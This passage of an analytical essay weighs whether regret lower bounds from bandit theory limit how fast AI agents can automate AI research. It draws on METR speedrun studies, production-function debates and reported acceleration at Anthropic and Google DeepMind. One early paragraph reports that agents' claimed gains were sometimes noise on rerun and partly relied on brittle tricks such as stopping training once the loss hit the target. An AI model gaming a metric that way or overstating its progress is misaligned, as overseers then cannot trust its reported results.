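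METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs, and experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Every agent logged progress, but when METR reran the scripts, it found that the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

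Opus 4.8, which had the longest run, gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, as much as a person would have for the same money. The rest of its budget raised this only to about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% after trying some 650 variants, which were mostly different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest relied on brittle tricks, such as ending training as soon as the loss reached the target.

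The horizon depends heavily on how much people must spend to make progress. If they need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and if they need $10,000, it grows to $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two did far better than Opus 4.8 in the August runs, so their horizons would probably be longer.

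### A record of 6.7 seconds

Brunborg (2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling*) cut the speedrun record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October. Brunborg used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data, and gave the model the most common continuations as hints. This one idea reduced the time by 83%, compared with 81% for all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

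In July, Opus 4.8 improved on record 78 by 1.5%, or about 1.3 seconds. If 80 seconds had been the best possible time, that gain would have closed almost a quarter of the remaining gap. Measured against the new record of 6.7 seconds, it closed 1.6%. The improved script still had a simple regret of at least 77 seconds; the exact figure is unknown because nobody knows whether 6.7 seconds can be beaten.

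Brunborg's table was a new part of the training system rather than a better value for an existing setting. If the search space keeps growing like this, the optimum keeps moving, and regret measured against any one record soon goes out of date.

### From a curve to an exponent

The best possible worst-case simple regret falls as T^(−ν/(2ν+d)), apart from constants and logarithms. To compare a measured curve with this rate, subtract the optimum from each score and plot the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of the number of trials. A power law gives a straight line. For two measurements, with regret r₁ after T₁ trials and r₂ after T₂, its downward slope is

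a = log(r₁/r₂) / log(T₂/T₁).

Setting a equal to ν/(2ν+d) and rearranging gives

d/ν = 1/a − 2.

Even perfect data would therefore yield only the ratio of d to ν.

Fable 5 needed 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after 8.7 days. Suppose for now that it ran trials at a constant rate, so that days can stand in for trials. If the optimum is the human record of 2,600, regret fell from 410 to 126 steps and the slope is 0.55. If the optimum is 2,400, regret fell from 610 to 326 and the slope is 0.29. Other assumptions give other answers:

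| Assumed optimum | Slope a | d/ν | d if ν = 5/2 | Predicted steps after 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 0.55 | −0.2 | impossible | 2,636 |
| 2,500 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2,595 |
| 2,400 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2,567 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 11 | 2,511 |
| 1,500 | 0.10 | 8.4 | 21 | 2,482 |

All five curves pass exactly through both measurements. The formula gives only slopes below 1/2, but an optimum above about 2,580 steps would require a steeper slope. That would show only that this objective is easier to search than the worst case. If noise hardly affected the search, the exponent would be ν/d instead, and every value of d in the table would be 5 higher.

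A third measurement between the first two would hardly help distinguish an optimum of 2,600 from one of 1,500. After about three days, halfway between the two measurements on a logarithmic scale, the curve for 2,600 passes through 2,827 steps and the curve for 1,500 through 2,861. That 34-step difference is smaller than the gap of about 54 steps that Prime Intellect found between two runs of the same model after a day. A much longer run would be more informative than closer measurements of this one, because the forecasts for 87 days differ by more than 150 steps.

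Taken literally, the formula also gives a negative number of inputs for the human speedrun. By METR's estimates, cumulative effort rose from about 330 hours at record 19 to 1,650 hours in April 2026, while training time fell by 57%. The slope would be about 0.53 if the optimum were zero seconds, and steeper for any higher optimum. However, hours of work are not trials, and the contestants kept adding new kinds of change to the search.

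### When days stand in for trials

Fable 5 apparently ran 811 experiments, or about 93 a day. At an even pace, the number of trials grew by a factor of 8.7 after the first day, which gives d = 3.6 with an optimum of 2,400 and ν = 5/2. If it ran 150 experiments on the first day, the factor is 5.4 and d is 1.7. If it ran only 60, d is 5.4.

The theory counts each training run as a trial, but an experiment can be one run, three runs of a borderline idea, or the eight required for a record. An agent should repeat its runs more often as the gains get smaller, and one that does will use more trials per experiment late in the search. Regret then appears to fall faster when plotted against experiments than when plotted against trials.

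### One task, five exponents

The other models in the August study provide a test of the whole approach. They worked on the same task from the same starting script, so d and ν should be the same for all of them. With days in place of trials and an assumed optimum of 2,400, the results are:

| Model | Slope a | d if ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.24 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.21 | 6.8 |
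| Opus 5 | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.09 | 22 |

The same task can't have both four and 22 inputs, so the slopes differ partly because the searchers differ and partly by chance. A lower bound limits how fast regret can fall in the worst case, but an inefficient searcher can reduce it more slowly. If this task were as hard as the worst case, the steepest slope would set an upper limit on d/ν.

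There is no evidence that the search is that hard. Random search with exact scores on a quadratic surface has a slope of 2/d⋆, where d⋆ is the effective number of hyperparameters that Lourie and colleagues defined. A slope of 0.29 would correspond to about seven effective hyperparameters and would not require a rough surface.

The slopes also depend on how Prime Intellect selected runs. It started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. If results after one day are normally distributed and two runs are typically 54 steps apart, the best of three is about 40 steps ahead of the average run. The published curve then starts from a lucky point and looks too flat. Moving Fable 5's first measurement back by 40 steps, with the optimum at 2,400, lowers d from 3.6 to 2.8.

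### Starting with the answers

The agents also began with prior knowledge, which is not included in the trial counts on the curves. METR saw this when it started some runs from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one that had become record 14. METR excluded those runs from its evidence and started from record 78 instead, because no model could name a later record. Starting there doesn't remove what the models know from the published literature. In the August study, the agents had no internet access, but their winning ingredients still resembled published methods.

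This knowledge changes a curve's shape as well as its starting point. An agent that tries the most promising published methods first will improve quickly, then slow down as they run out. In the earlier formula T ≈ σ²/(pε²), the number of trials depends on p, the probability that a proposal is good enough. If p falls steeply as the target gets stricter, the curve flattens as it would for a rough function of many inputs, even if the objective is smooth and has few inputs.

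An agent that only recombines known methods may also level off well above the true optimum. Suppose the best combination Fable 5 could propose needs 2,700 steps. Its regret against that floor fell from 310 to 26 steps, a slope of 1.15. Each model could have a different floor, which would not be visible in the data until that model had stopped improving for a long time.

With so many free choices, researchers can't identify d or ν from the published curves, or even usefully narrow down their ratio. To estimate the ratio, they would need a task with a known best value, a count of every training run, several searches all run to full length, and some evidence that the objective is as hard as the worst case. A benchmark table that lists the score of every configuration supplies the known best value, but only for a small, fixed search space. The agents' largest opportunities on the speedrun came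 from changes nobody had listed.

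## Whether the bounds limit how fast AI research can be automated

If each improvement takes many more trials than the last, and every trial uses compute, AI agents can't speed up research indefinitely just by thinking faster. O’Shei (2026) makes an informal argument of this kind in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. A faster team can write scripts and debug failures in hours instead of days, but it still needs cluster time to find out which of its ideas work. The regret lower bounds seem to make this argument rigorous because they cover every search method, but applying them to the pace of research requires several more assumptions.

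### The argument step by step

1. Developers find better AI systems by running trials of an unknown objective.
2. The objective has many inputs and limited smoothness.
3. Every trial uses compute.
4. By the lower bound, halving the remaining shortfall multiplies the number of trials by a large factor, whatever the method.
5. So each further gain takes ever more compute, however capable the searcher.

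O'Shei argues from engineering practice that testing ideas takes compute, which holds back acceleration. The claims about inputs, smoothness and the growing number of trials come from bandit theory. Combining the two is a reconstruction that should not be attributed to O'Shei or the theorists.

Even if we grant every premise, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With five inputs and ν = 5/2, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many trials. A laboratory that doubles its total number of trials every year therefore halves its shortfall every four years, for as long as it can keep doubling. But each halving gains half as much as the one before. Starting from a shortfall of 0.1, the first halving gains 0.05 and the fourth about 0.006, and no amount of searching can gain more than 0.1 in total. On this argument, progress slows mainly because a fixed search space runs out of improvements.

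### What researchers see besides the score

In the bandit model, a trial returns one noisy number. Chi and colleagues describe a machine-learning scientist as looking instead at where the loss spikes, how large the gradients are, and which tokens the model gets wrong. The scientist then infers which part of the algorithm is failing and changes it. One informative failure can rule out a whole family of untried designs.

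The value of extra feedback can be calculated for the case where each trial also returns the slope of the objective in every direction, with normal noise of a fixed size. A hidden peak of height 2ε and width w has slopes of order ε/w, which are easier to detect than the height when w is small. Repeating the counting argument with slopes in place of heights lowers the exponent from 2 + d/ν to 2 + (d − 2)/ν, for ν above 1. With ν = 5/2, halving the shortfall takes 111 times as many trials for 14 inputs, instead of 194, and 9 times as many for five, instead of 16. The improvement is modest because the surface is flat away from the peak, so a slope measured there doesn't indicate where the peak is.

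These would also have to be gradients with respect to settings such as the learning rate and the data mixture, whereas ordinary training computes gradients with respect to the model's weights.

A good diagnosis can help far more than a slope, because it draws on knowledge of how training works. The hard functions in the proofs leave nothing to diagnose, since all runs outside the right cell look the same. How much diagnosis helps in practice therefore depends on how often a poor run contains clues to a better one, which the theorems don't address.

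Researchers also read each other's papers. A published result saves the reader a trial, but someone had to run that trial, so it still counts toward the field's total. This argument works well for rules of thumb, such as a customary weight decay, but less well for theory. μTransfer, for example, came out of a mathematical analysis of very wide networks. Engineers still had to train models to check it, but far fewer than searches on large models would have needed.

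### How hard the real objective is

The tuning problems researchers have measured look much easier than the worst case. On a roughly quadratic surface like those Lourie and colleagues found, halving the shortfall takes only four times as many trials. The laboratory in the earlier example would therefore halve its shortfall every two years instead of every four.

The factor of four comes from noise alone and applies even to a choice between two designs, so a weak version of the argument holds without assuming anything about dimension or smoothness. The strong version, with factors of 194 or worse, requires an objective close to the hardest in its class. The evidence that the objective is easier than that comes from small models and predefined settings, so it doesn't establish that the space of all training algorithms has one broad basin.

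The search space also keeps growing. For example, no one's search space included Brunborg's table of token sequences until Brunborg added it. A bound proved for a fixed set of configurations can't limit how quickly people or agents add to that set.

Finding an input worth adding is also a search, and perhaps a hard one, but the theorems give no rate for it because the space being searched is not fixed. Step 4 of the argument holds only while the search space stays the same.

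### What one more trial costs

Better systems may make trials need less compute. Chi and colleagues stress that a better objective or update rule raises the capability obtained from each unit of compute in every later run. They contrast this with faster low-level code, which can't exceed the speed of the hardware, and with better data, which is limited by the finite supply of human text.

Suppose each halving of the shortfall means that all later trials need only 1/m as much compute. If a halving takes 16 times as many trials as the one before, it takes 16/m times as much compute. With m = 2 the factor is 8, and compute per halving stops growing only at m = 16. On a quadratic peak, m = 4 is enough. In a fixed search space, m can't stay that high, because even the best configuration takes some compute to train. The total saving per trial is therefore limited, while the number of trials keeps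 rising. Savings in compute per trial can keep offsetting that rise indefinitely only if the search space keeps growing too.

The saving may not reach the largest runs either, if a laboratory uses it to train a bigger model. At that scale a laboratory may afford only one run of each configuration. By the earlier formula for comparing two configurations, a difference must then be about 4σ to be detected reliably. With the noise that Kim and colleagues measured, σ = 0.0082, the detectable difference is 0.032, or about 1% of a loss of 3. With the lowest figure in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, σ = 0.0002, it is 0.0008. Whether noise is a serious obstacle at the frontier depends on which value of σ is closer to the noise in those runs.

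Laboratories get around this by testing ideas on small models or short runs, but the results don't always carry over. In Chi and colleagues' benchmark, the agents could check a quick substitute metric as often as they liked before the long run that decided the score. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original code. But some research needs no frontier-scale trial. An engineer who speeds up a trained model's text generation can measure the gain in minutes.

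### However capable the searcher

A more capable searcher gets more out of the same effort. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

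This fits the bound, which sets a minimum number of trials but allows searchers above that minimum to differ widely in efficiency. If effort followed a power law with the same exponent in both groups, the better model would divide the effort by 1.8 at every target. For the same effort, that speedup would reduce the shortfall ε by only 14% where effort grows as 1/ε⁴, and by 26% where it grows as 1/ε². The pilot can't confirm that the exponents were equal. It also measured hours of human work rather than trials, and a group might have saved hours by running more trials.

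### The dispute over experiment compute

Forecasters usually approach the question with a production function, a formula from economics that relates output to inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. With C fixed, doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labor. Ten times the labor gives 3.5 times the rate, and there is no ceiling, because labor can always make up for missing compute.

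That last feature is an assumption, and much of the dispute turns on it. Suppose instead that the two inputs hardly substitute for each other, with a rate of 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/C). This second formula is only an illustration, with the weights borrowed from Greenblatt's. Holding experiment compute at its starting level of 1 gives:

| Research labor | Rate, Greenblatt's formula | Rate, weak substitution |
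|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.2 |

The columns are similar at four times the labor but have very different values at a hundred times, so evidence from modest speed-ups can't show which formula is right for large ones.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the claim that overall progress at Anthropic has doubled. Overall capability also depends on training compute, which AI labor doesn't increase, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiment compute matter about equally, labor must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report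 about 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, had estimated that a fourfold labor speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

Cotra expects the effect to compound, as better models speed up work on their successors. That requires the speed-up of labor to keep growing. A constant speed-up would not sustain the faster pace, because each new improvement takes more work than the last.

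Tadepalli thinks experiment compute explains more of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a laboratory has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for testing ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, the rate of progress is then multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Doubling the rate therefore takes only twice the labor and twice the compute, with labor accounting for 55% of the gain. METR had attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and counting only 55% of that gives about 44%.

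The weak point is the assumption that each extra unit of experiment compute costs the same as the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli makes this assumption but concedes that it is probably false. If the price rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, AI's share would return to 80%. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who no longer feels limited by writing code, only by ideas and compute.

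Both sides can accept that researcher's remark, but they disagree about how much compute a laboratory can add. A laboratory that moves chips from other uses to experiments, raising the experimental share from 25% to 50%, doubles its experiment compute and can double it only once more this way. After that, it has to buy more chips or find experiments that need less compute.

### A production function is not a regret bound

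The exponents 0.45 and ν/(2ν + d) measure different things. The first comes from Greenblatt's formula, in which doubling experiment compute raises the yearly rate of progress by 37% for as long as the extra compute lasts. The second applies to bandit problems, where doubling the total number of trials lowers the worst-case shortfall only once, by 16% when ν = 5/2 and there are five inputs.

The production function describes typical returns across a research field whose search space keeps changing. Its exponents are judgements or fits to past data, so they can be wrong, or hold for one decade but not the next. A regret bound is proven, but it applies only to the worst case in a fixed class of functions.

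The bandit model resembles the weak-substitution column in one respect. For the hardest functions in the class, extra thinking between trials helps only until the searcher makes the best possible use of the scores. After that, only more trials help. The theorem doesn't show how much labor a real research program would need to reach that point, and the limit on what extra thinking can achieve may be too high to matter in practice.

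### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed company-level evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

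The public estimate is based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models are included, the figure is 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

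Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's 80% figure for AI's contribution is a tentative guess, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

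Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion about bottlenecks, which is the one most relevant to the argument from the bounds.

Anthropic's own statements have shifted as well. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic declared that its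 threshold for dramatic acceleration had been met, but it based this on what it expects from future models, which is not evidence about returns so far.

A doubled pace shows only that inputs grew fast enough to outweigh any fall in returns for a year, so it is easily compatible with steep diminishing returns to labor. If the staff's figure of 12 for labor is right and algorithms improve two to three times as fast, the exponent on labor is log 2/log 12 to log 3/log 12, or 0.28 to 0.44. That is below the 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, and it would be lower still if experiment compute also rose. The 12 is self-reported, though, and people are poor judges of their own speed.

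Returns to trials are harder to measure. An outsider would need to know how many experiments Anthropic ran in each period, how large they were and how much each improved the models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Those figures would help separate labor from experiment compute, but they would not include the gain per experiment.

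### Google DeepMind's steady one

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) came to the opposite conclusion about its own laboratory, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the laboratory's capability index had risen at a steady rate while AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, and that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

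On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu, speaking to the Financial Times, did not claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

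Both statements may be true. AI can contribute a lot to each model without raising the overall rate of progress if improvements are getting harder to find about as fast as AI's contribution grows. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements, or the remark may have been partly promotion. Four releases in five weeks don't measure capability, since a company can release several versions of one advance.

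The index has stayed steady as AI labor has grown, as one would expect if experiment compute were the limit. Crediting Argon's score to extra compute also suggests that compute is the limit. But the index would also stay steady if AI-written code had replaced human code without adding much research, which is quite likely given 88% human involvement. Google DeepMind could test these explanations by giving some of its teams more experiment compute and others more AI labor, then comparing what they find.
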